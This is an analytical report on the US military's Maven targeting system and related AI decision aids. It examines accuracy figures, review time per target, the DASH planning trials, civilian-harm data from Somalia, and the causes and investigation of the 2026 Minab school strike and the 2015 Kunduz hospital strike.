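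Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one interim exercise. Developers worked in 90-day cycles that matched the exercise calendar. The corps set goals instead of fixed specifications, sometimes gave two companies the same task, and used the next exercise to see whose version worked. At least 21 companies took part. Their engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the software and noted what annoyed them. When soldiers saw that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, they told the developers, who improved it.

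The arrangement changed several jobs. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan became the corps's "AI fires officer", responsible for making the system work for artillery. Staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes gained direct access to satellite data that they had struggled to get. Operators took on the new task of deciding whether an algorithm was fit to use that day, and some switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

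This is the best public sign that Maven's users can judge its advice sensibly. They began as sceptics, and one soldier said early on, in cruder terms, that it didn't work. They came to rely on it but still rejected it when it got worse. However, Probasco doesn't count how often they switched an algorithm off too late, or switched off one that was still better than they were. Soldiers also notice false detections more easily than missed ones, so an algorithm that stops finding launchers under snow may seem to work well.

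### Twenty people and two thousand

The exercises produced Maven's most repeated statistic. According to Probasco, a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as the US cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and was reputed to be the most efficient in American history.

Probasco does not define "performance". General Erik Kurilla, who then led the corps, judged the project by the efficiency of targeting, so the comparison presumably concerns speed or the number of targets handled. The study gives no times, error rates or estimate of how many practice targets the cell got wrong, partly because it was about how the Army built the system and because Probasco considered operational details unsuitable for publication.

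The two groups also did different work, since the 2003 cell supported an invasion and the corps's cell was demonstrating what it could do in exercises. The 20 do not include the companies' engineers or the people who labelled images for training, so some of the labour moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. The software still probably saved a great deal of work, because the older process was manual, from collecting the data to matching munitions and asking permission.

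Later versions of the claim are stronger. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) cites Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, as saying that the small team had exceeded the 2003 cell. Probasco reported that Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. In a 2025 speech, Whitworth described that rate as a current ability.

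If 20 people made 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If a second person from the group checked every decision, each person would have 36 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to dismiss a highlighted shadow, but it is too short to examine a target folder.

### How accurate are the algorithms?

Bloomberg published the best-known accuracy figures in 2024. The corps's analysts identified objects correctly about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and under 30% in poor conditions. Developers have retrained the models many times since, so these figures are out of date.

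By that account, the aid was less accurate than its users, unlike the one in the radar example. Suppose an analyst who is right 84% of the time and a tool that is right 60% of the time each label 1,000 objects, and their mistakes are independent. Only the tool would be right on 96 objects, and only the analyst on 336. An analyst who always deferred to the tool would drop from 840 correct labels to 600. To improve, the analyst would have to accept the tool's label more than 3.5 times as often when only the tool was right as when only the analyst was, measured as a share of each group. At that accuracy, the case for Maven rested on its ability to search images that analysts had no time to open.

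According to Manson's book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow and tanks that had lost their turrets also caused errors in Ukraine. The first generation of models scored below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

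No accuracy figure appears to be public for the version that US forces used against Iran in 2026. The detection models have probably improved since 2024, given how much AI has improved overall. But an average would not help much, because the corps found that accuracy depends on the weather and the ground. A staff needs the figure for the place it is about to attack.

### A standing programme with 100,000 users

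In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend the platform to thousands of users at five of its major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). That summer, Probasco noted that the corps's version still had no guaranteed long-term funding. That changed in 2026, when the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, giving it a lasting place in the department's plans and budget.

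More than 100,000 personnel were using the Maven Smart System by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A year earlier, a senior official had said that fewer than 50,000 of the Pentagon's 3 million people used any form of AI in their jobs, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October.

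Allies are also adopting Maven. NATO members joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, and NATO announced in 2025 that it had bought a version for its own operations command. Poland signed a contract in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). The platform can restrict what each user sees by role and clearance, which makes sharing with allies easier. But an allied officer could then approve a target without seeing all the evidence that an American analyst saw.

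Training is the least documented part of this expansion. Soldiers in the corps learned from engineers working beside them and practised on each new version within months. That method cannot scale to 100,000 people, many of whom will never meet a developer. CSET has recommended that units using decision aids go through regular certification and appoint a responsible AI officer to teach colleagues about the software and report its failures. It is not publicly known how far Maven's users do either, or whether any of them practise with wrong or missing recommendations, the kind of training that helped the Berlin students.

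The services also worry that their personnel will trust AI too little. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with AI agents.

### The Iran war and the time for review

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to an interview with Manson, *Project maven military ai katrina manson*. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to Klare, officials said Maven had helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons.

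The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed them, so any figure for review time depends on assumptions. Suppose that two people examine each target separately and that each reviewer has ten hours a day for this work. The time each reviewer can give to a target is then

minutes per target = (reviewers × 10 × 60) ÷ (targets per day × 2).

| Targets per day | With 20 reviewers | With 100 reviewers |
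|---|---|---|
| 340 (average over 38 days) | 18 minutes | 88 minutes |
| 1,000 (first day) | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5,000 (reported capacity with language models) | 1.2 minutes | 6 minutes |

At the war's average pace, even a small staff could have spent longer on each target than the roughly seven minutes physicians spent on each patient in the intensive care experiment, so the pace did not make careful review impossible. At the system's reported capacity, careful review would be nearly impossible unless the staff grew with the target list.

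The table's times for the first day are too short. Albergotti's sources say that the US had built its list of fixed targets over decades, that military lawyers had checked it, and that people normally review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Including two days of preparation would double the times for the first day's targets. The AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, so it would be wrong to assume that Maven proposed all 13,000.

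In another respect, the table overstates the time available to review each target, because it counts only the targets that US forces struck. If reviewers rejected one nomination for every one they approved, they would have had half as long for each. Old targets also need attention, since a building's use can change after it goes on a list, as happened with a school in Minab.

Hiring more reviewers would not give the person who approves the strikes more time for each target. One commander working a 12-hour day could spend about two minutes on each of 340 targets, or 43 seconds on each of 1,000. Commanders can delegate approval or approve targets in batches. But a commander who approves a batch is approving the staff's procedure, much as the Israeli commanders did when they approved a list based on a sample.

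### Machine-written plans in the DASH trials

Maven also suggests courses of action. The Air Force has tested other tools that do this in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these trials, software teams, mostly from companies, watch military crews plan without help, build tools within about two weeks, and then compare results.

| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
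|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Plan a full course of action |
| Time for the software | Under 10 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time for people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Quality of the software's options | On par with people overall; 70% valid for one tool | 97% viable for the best tool |
| Quality of people's options | On par with the software | 48% viable |

The figures for DASH 2 come from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and from a general who spoke to The War Zone. As an example of a bad option, the general said the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. An experienced planner would spot the mistake if the plan mentioned the weather.

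Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A planner who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read those for a single problem, three times as long as people took to write their own plans. In practice, the planner would look at only the few that the software ranked highest, and so depend on that ranking.

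The DASH 3 result looks much more impressive. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, adds that the organisers saw no hallucinations (confident inventions by the AI). The simulation could not include bad weather, so the organisers simulated it by hand. The trial may therefore not have tested the weakness found two months earlier.

The Air Force judged the plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team running the trial, announced the results. The number of plans and the scoring rules are not public, and it is unclear whether the judges knew which plans a machine had written.

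Ohlund acknowledged other limits to Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet in the briefing material beforehand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for use, and writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

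The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% is the score for people in general. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best crew, or the average tool and the average crew. The software would probably still be much faster, but its lead in quality might shrink considerably with experienced planners and familiar problems.

The published results don't show what people did with the software's bad plans. People whose own plans worked less than half the time may not recognise the 3% of the best tool's plans that would fail. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good foundation, which suggests that at least some users edited the plans before accepting them. The Air Force could plant flawed plans in the next trial to see whether users catch them.

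The 2026 trials have not filled the gap. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) says that Ohlund reported another big gain in speed after a larger trial in May, while the analysis was still under way. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later sprint in which researchers collected data on workload, but it gives no error rates.

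### Did Maven raise civilian deaths in Somalia?

Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, published a study of Maven's early use in November 2026. Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
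| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths reflects the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to at least 31 of 153, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

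A bigger problem is that shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Shabibi acknowledges them, and writes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

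The casualty records also have limits. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the pre-2019 information. If Airwars searched more thoroughly after taking over, the second period would show more deaths for that reason alone. The official count is no better guide. In early 2020, US Africa Command still accepted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020).

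The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused the deaths, that it made no difference, or that civilians would have fared worse without it. Shabibi concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, and the Somali figures support this. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but offered no figures.

The study describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people wrongly decided that it was a threat. When software detects more objects, staff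 have more of these judgments to make, often in a hurry.

Researchers would have to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same period, to separate its effect from that of looser rules. The US military may not have the records to do this. In February 2024 it hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped find them. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication AI had been used at any point in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of the AI-assisted ones.

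The NGA already labels AI-generated intelligence products with a standard disclosure. If staffs kept that label in the target folder, along with the algorithm version and the reviewer's decision, investigators could at least tell which strikes to compare.

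## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy base, and US records still listed it as military. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review have reportedly named over-reliance on the Maven Smart System as one cause. Other people with knowledge of the strike blame poor intelligence work or commanders in a hurry.

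Iranian authorities reported the first strikes at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the first day of the Iranian working week, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Satellite images show at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and a seventh that appears to have struck the school directly. The weapon was probably a US Tomahawk cruise missile. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that only a handful of US allies have Tomahawks, and that neither Iran nor Israel does. The accuracy of the hits suggests that the missile struck where its planners had aimed it and that the mistake was in the choice of target.

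The highest death toll, 182, comes from Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 adults dead. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, still gave those figures. By November, Iran's Press TV put the total at 168, including 123 children aged 7 to 12, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Since 168 appears first as the number of children killed and later as the total, an early report may have confused the two. The lower totals are probably closer to the truth.

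### How the school stayed on the target list

The US military chooses most fixed targets long before a war. Specialist analysts designate a building years in advance and may not look at it again until somebody considers striking it, a former senior defence official says in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the main database, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used the agency's information to set the coordinates for the strike.

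The Minab entry was presumably correct at first, but the site then changed. Information about the site's history comes from Newswav's article and two Chinese summaries of American investigations. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026) summarizes CNN's investigation, and CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's.

| Date | Evidence about the building |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show it in the same compound as the base |
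| 2016 | A fence separates it from the base, and it has its own entrance |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | Images show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch |
| 2019 | A US intelligence analyst notices the changes and records them |
| December 2025 | Images show people apparently playing in the yard |

The analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that had no link to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official list from which the military develops targets. The note therefore never reached a commander. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence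 databases have never been connected to MIDB. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

"Missing data" comes closest to explaining this step, although the data existed in one part of the intelligence system and was not visible to another. Automation bias cannot explain it, because no decision aid had given any advice. Lack of time cannot explain it either, because the note sat unread for more than six years.

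The reviews that did take place are harder to excuse. Senator Kaine, a Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after the analyst raised concerns (Kaine, 2026). The Decoder also reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database. If each reviewer started from the existing entry, the later reviews added little to the earlier ones.

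The age of the pictures the reviewers saw also matters. According to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder, the imagery was seven years old. An image from 2019 would already have shown the fence, the separate entrance, the play area and the painted walls, so anyone who used one failed to recognise visible evidence of a school. CNN's sources instead described information about ten years old, and an image from before the fence went up would have shown much less. More recent pictures would help a reviewer who had only the older image more than one who failed to recognise the school in the 2019 image.

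People make that kind of mistake without software. Crootof attributes two earlier US strikes on civilians in Afghanistan to confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous information as support for what one already believes. In Minab, the entry listed the building as "military", and a real base stood beside it. Like the "assumed enemy" label on the Vincennes, the entry recorded an assumption that would have taken a lot of evidence to overturn.

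### The last days before the war

Three people told CNN that Pentagon leaders pressed Central Command and its intelligence analysts to supply targets quickly during the final stage of planning and for weeks afterwards. The analysts could not update every entry in time, so they began with the missile sites, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened US forces. They did not update many lower-priority entries, including the one for the school.

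Both MIDB and MARS carried alerts that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were embedded in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Senior commanders went ahead anyway, and two of Cohen's sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

Lack of time explains this step better than automation bias does, but the government largely created the shortage itself, because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare a fixed site with a recent image and search for it online, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. Real checks may take longer, and the analysts had other work, but the task was still feasible for a military that had been compiling its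 list for decades.

The analysts had good reason to check launchers first, because launchers move and can kill US troops. Leaving unchecked targets on the strike list was much harder to justify. A strike on a low-priority building next to a naval base could probably have waited a week without much military disadvantage. A rule against striking any target until someone had updated its entry would have spared the school without delaying attacks on the launchers.

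The commanders had some reason not to follow the warning. If the same warning appeared on every Iranian entry, they could not use it to identify which entries were wrong, and following it strictly would have meant postponing the campaign. Clinicians face a similar problem with alarms that are mostly false. But a warning on so many entries was also a sign that the list as a whole was not ready.

According to Albergotti, reviewers who notice an anomaly during the usual review in the last day or two before a strike can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this in Minab. The software check happens only after a person becomes suspicious, and the outdated entry gave reviewers little reason to be.

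Vetting by intelligence agencies has a similar weakness, because it happens only if someone requests it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is not publicly known whether Central Command requested it. If staff chose which targets to send for vetting, an entry describing the school as a naval facility would have given them no particular reason to send it.

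### Explanations from March to October

People initially suspected that AI was to blame. US forces were using Maven with Anthropic's Claude built into it, and the company's dispute with the Pentagon was in the news. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes and asked whether the Pentagon planned to investigate the attack as a war crime.

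On 18 March Albergotti reported that the blame lay with the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. His sources thought AI was unlikely to make this error. An internet search could have prevented it, and the school appeared even in Iranian business listings.

This account is convincing about where the error came from, since the building was on the list long before US forces had a language model. Its evidence about what happened in February is weaker, because the sources were former officials and people who knew parts of the campaign, and much of what they described was how the process normally works. An AI system could have found the school, but that does not show that anyone used it to look. The former defence official in the Reader Supported News article also said that intelligence agencies build their target databases on Maven,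 which makes it harder to separate the human list from the AI system.

Crootof, writing in April, agreed that bad data was the likely source, but argued that whether AI played a part was the wrong question. In Crootof's view, the Pentagon's process for selecting targets was deeply flawed, and using AI in it could multiply old mistakes. The best evidence Crootof gives that the problem is older than Maven comes from Afghanistan, where a study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm. But a "flawed process" can include almost anything from an unconnected database to a hasty commander, so the details that emerged later are needed to make the diagnosis specific.

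By July, CNN's sources were blaming senior commanders for bypassing the warnings. That month, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argued that AI could matter even if it did not create the faulty intelligence, because it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment.

Bloomberg published the fullest account on 19 September, citing officials involved in the unreleased review. It listed four causes: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline of a newsletter summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), mentions only the last. According to CCTV's summary, some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven, and some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the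 basic intelligence on possible targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

The staff's expectation is the best evidence of automation bias in the case, but it isn't a typical omission error. If Maven was not checking the age or consistency of the records, the absence of a warning gave no information about them, and the staff had misunderstood what the system did. A short briefing could have corrected that misunderstanding. Practice with a failing aid, such as the Berlin engineering students had, would have helped only if it had included an outdated record.

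Staff who never looked for contrary evidence because no flag appeared would show the weak form of automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' test, since such evidence was available in public satellite images and business listings. But if an analyst had no time to look at low-priority sites, whoever set the deadline is at fault.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are also in tension. CNN reported that commanders overrode a warning from the military's own systems that the data was old, while Bloomberg reported that staff expected Maven to warn them, which suggests that they had not seen a warning. The accounts can both be true if senior commanders knew of a general notice about Iranian data while more junior staff expected Maven to flag particular entries. If the staff also saw the general notice, trust in Maven is a weaker explanation, because they would have had to ignore an explicit warning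 from one system because Maven gave none.

In October, EconoTimes reported, citing Bloomberg, that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said at a conference that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. He was no longer in command and was giving an opinion about how such decisions work.

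The claim could still fit Albergotti's account of a list that people had built over decades. Maven can rank known targets, so it may have proposed a site that analysts had entered years before, repeating the database's mistake. A busy reviewer could have taken the recommendation for independent confirmation, and approving the site on that basis would be an error of commission as well as omission.

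Blaming the intelligence also shifts responsibility away from Maven and Central Command, while blaming Maven shifts it away from the commanders who bypassed the warnings. Palantir's reply puts the responsibility back on the military. Since nearly all the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how far an interest in shifting blame shaped what they said.

Imagining each cause removed in turn is another way to compare them. If someone had copied the analyst's note into MIDB in 2019, the school would probably have come off the list, whatever the staff thought of Maven. If the analysts had had two more weeks, they might have reached the low-priority entries, though earlier reviewers had years and missed the change. If the staff had known that Maven did not check for old data, some might have checked for it themselves, but only if their commanders had given them time.

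Without Maven, the database error would have remained, but a staff working by hand would probably have prepared fewer targets for the first day and might not have reached a low-priority building in Minab. Maven may therefore have contributed more by making more strikes possible than through anyone's trust in its advice. The unconnected note best explains how the school became a target, and haste best explains why nobody caught the mistake in February. Automation bias is also a plausible cause, but a smaller one on the public evidence.

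### The civilian harm programme

At least some of the staff cuts Bloomberg lists affected people whose job was to prevent mistakes like this. In August 2022, under President Biden, the Pentagon released its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It then adopted a formal policy, hired about 166 people across the department and set up institutions to reduce civilian harm from its operations. Crootof writes that under Hegseth the Pentagon scrapped the policies, eliminated the posts and closed the institutions.

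Under the action plan, specialists in populations and infrastructure were to advise commanders on the people and buildings around a target, and staffs were to question their own assumptions to guard against misidentification. For the base in Minab, this would have meant asking what the building beyond the fence was. Nobody else in the targeting cycle has that as a main task, since analysts look for military uses and lawyers usually apply the law to facts that others supply.

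Even so, the programme might not have saved the school. The 166 posts covered the whole department, and many of the staff did not review individual targets. If all 166 had worked on the first day's list of about 1,000 targets, each would have had about six, but the programme was not designed to work that way. The school's entry was also wrong throughout the programme's existence. Analysts had apparently been revalidating it since 2019, and the new staff did not stop this.

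The programme would have had its best chance in the last days before the war, when a specialist with the authority to object could have asked why Central Command was about to strike targets whose database entries it had not refreshed. The CNN account suggests the answer would have been "expediency", and the commanders who bypassed the databases' warnings might have bypassed the specialist too. But a named colleague is harder to ignore than a warning on a screen, and the objection would have left a record.

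Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. If he is right about the shortage, restoring the 166 posts would not be enough, because the Pentagon would also need more analysts to keep the database up to date.

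### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military has added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence to show civilian activity around a target, and has tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

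The remedy thus includes more AI, even though officials partly attributed the failure to over-reliance on it. Software can compare thousands of sites with recent images and public maps in the time an analyst needs for a few, without the boredom that can make an analyst less careful with low-priority sites. The Biden-era action plan had also called for AI tools to reduce civilian harm. Some targeting experts suggested a cross-check against public maps to the Los Angeles Times, and this might well have identified the school.

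The danger is that analysts will stop checking buildings the software has not flagged. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 buildings, 10 have become schools or clinics. The software flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990 buildings, so analysts have 108 flags to examine, and only one in twelve is correct. The remaining school or clinic is among the 892 unflagged buildings. If analysts used to look briefly at every building and now look only at flagged ones, nobody will find it, much as the breast-screening readers missed cancers that the AI had not flagged.

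Before the strike, some staff mistakenly believed that Maven would warn them of outdated data. That belief is now partly true, which makes it harder to resist. Central Command could measure how much analysts rely on these warnings by secretly adding known civilian sites to exercise target lists, suppressing some of the warnings and counting how many sites the analysts still caught. It is not publicly known whether Central Command has tried this.

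Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence databases. An analyst who sees a flag must get someone to change the entry in MIDB, or the correction will stay in a separate system, as the note from 2019 did. The next staff to use the database might then find the same building still listed as military. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause deadly errors, according to The Yeshiva World.

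The stricter rule on updating targets may do more good than the new software, because it could prevent strikes on unchecked entries regardless of what Maven shows. Database entries were already supposed to be updated before use in February, but senior commanders did not wait for the updates. The new rule could fail in the same way unless commanders who override it have to record the reason and answer for the decision.

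### An inquiry that nobody outside has seen

Officials involved in the internal inquiry said that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the military was probably responsible, according to CCTV. Within a week, Cohen reports, the first two stages of a battle damage assessment pointed to the United States. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence.

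The reason is disputed. Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon was "in damage control" after a DIA assessment of earlier strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president's claim to have "obliterated" them. The agency's director later lost his job. A US official told Cohen that a separate inquiry, which the Pentagon had announced in March, was meant to replace the third stage because a strike this serious needed an independent investigator. This is a reasonable argument for a separate inquiry, but one source insisted that the inquiry and the third stage could have gone ahead together.

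A general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named, led the inquiry and submitted a first version in April to Central Command, which kept it. The official said this was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. It is still awkward for Central Command to control a report about its own leaders, who reportedly bypassed the warnings. Only a handful of officers were allowed to see what the interviews had revealed, although other commanders were still striking Iran and could have learned from it.

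Public statements have been evasive. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

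Democrats in Congress have repeatedly asked for the findings. Lawmakers demanded them on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and about two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account. Kaine's letter of 24 July contained seven questions for Hegseth, with a deadline of 14 August. The most useful questions for preventing a repeat were how analysts can report a concern about a target and what review then follows. If analysts had no formal way to report concerns in 2019, the one who left the note in an unconnected tool may have had nowhere better to put it.

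On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the nearly finished report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Also on 15 October, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, called for the report's release (*Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay*, 2026). In late November the Pentagon had still not published it.

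The UN mission went further than any American body and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. A mistake alone would not normally be a war crime, so the accusation depends heavily on what the people who approved the target knew. The evidence that commanders had bypassed warnings about their data would be relevant, but proof that they did so may be in the unpublished report.

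The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, announced any punishment or named anyone at fault. Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) reported on 22 November that the Iranian government had submitted evidence about the strike to courts in the United States and four European countries. In early December, the National Iranian American Council and eight Iranians who had lost loved ones in the war asked a US federal court to rule that Trump had violated the Constitution by attacking without Congress's approval, according to Common Dreams' *In 'Pioneering' Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (2026). That case concerns the decision to go to war, so even a victory would not establish who was responsible for leaving the school on the target list.

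## Who answers for the decision: the Kunduz hospital strike and the law of command

The Pentagon has not released its report on Minab, but it published the inquiry into an earlier strike on a protected building. Early on 3 October 2015, a US AC-130U gunship destroyed the main building of a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières, or MSF) in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. The AC-130U circles its target and fires from its side. MSF's *Initial reaction* (2016) gives the toll as 42 dead, including 14 staff.

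The crew in the Kunduz strike had to decide whether to trust what a machine showed them, although no AI had recommended the target. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) records what the machine showed and what the crew said to each other.

### What the targeting system showed

The Taliban had seized Kunduz on 28 September. US special forces were holding a police compound in the city, and allied Afghan troops planned to clear a nearby intelligence-agency building, which they believed the Taliban controlled. The US ground commander passed the building's coordinates to the gunship through a controller, a soldier who directs air strikes by radio. Neither could see the building.

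A threat from the ground had pushed the aircraft into a wider orbit, where its sensors were less accurate. When the operator of its TV camera entered the coordinates, the camera pointed at a field about 330 metres from the right building. The operator searched the area and found a large compound, the hospital, that looked more likely to be the target. The fire control officer then reset the target location to that compound, "since that's most likely what it is".

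Later the aircraft moved directly overhead, and when the operator entered the coordinates again, the camera pointed at the right building. The operator compared it to a county prison and asked the crew to be "100% sure" before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy" and the pilot did not respond. The navigator then told the controller that the coordinates led to an open field, which was no longer true, and asked for a description.

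The controller relayed the Afghans' description, given through an interpreter, of a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the intended building had a vehicle gate only on the south. A crew member later wrote that this had given them "100% certainty". The investigators noted that the description would have fitted a typical Afghan urban area.

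The Kunduz strike is a better example of algorithm aversion than the Vincennes case because the crew set aside a correct machine reading in favor of a verbal description. They had seen the system point to the wrong place once, although their training had explained why this could happen. They had also already chosen the hospital, so they may have been defending their own guess as much as distrusting the machine.

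*U.S. Department of Defense Releases Report of Investigation* (2016) notes that a magazine investigation suggested Afghan forces had deliberately misled the Americans because the hospital treated Taliban fighters. Just Security's *The MSF Airstrike Report* counters that the coordinates the Afghans supplied were those of the intended building.

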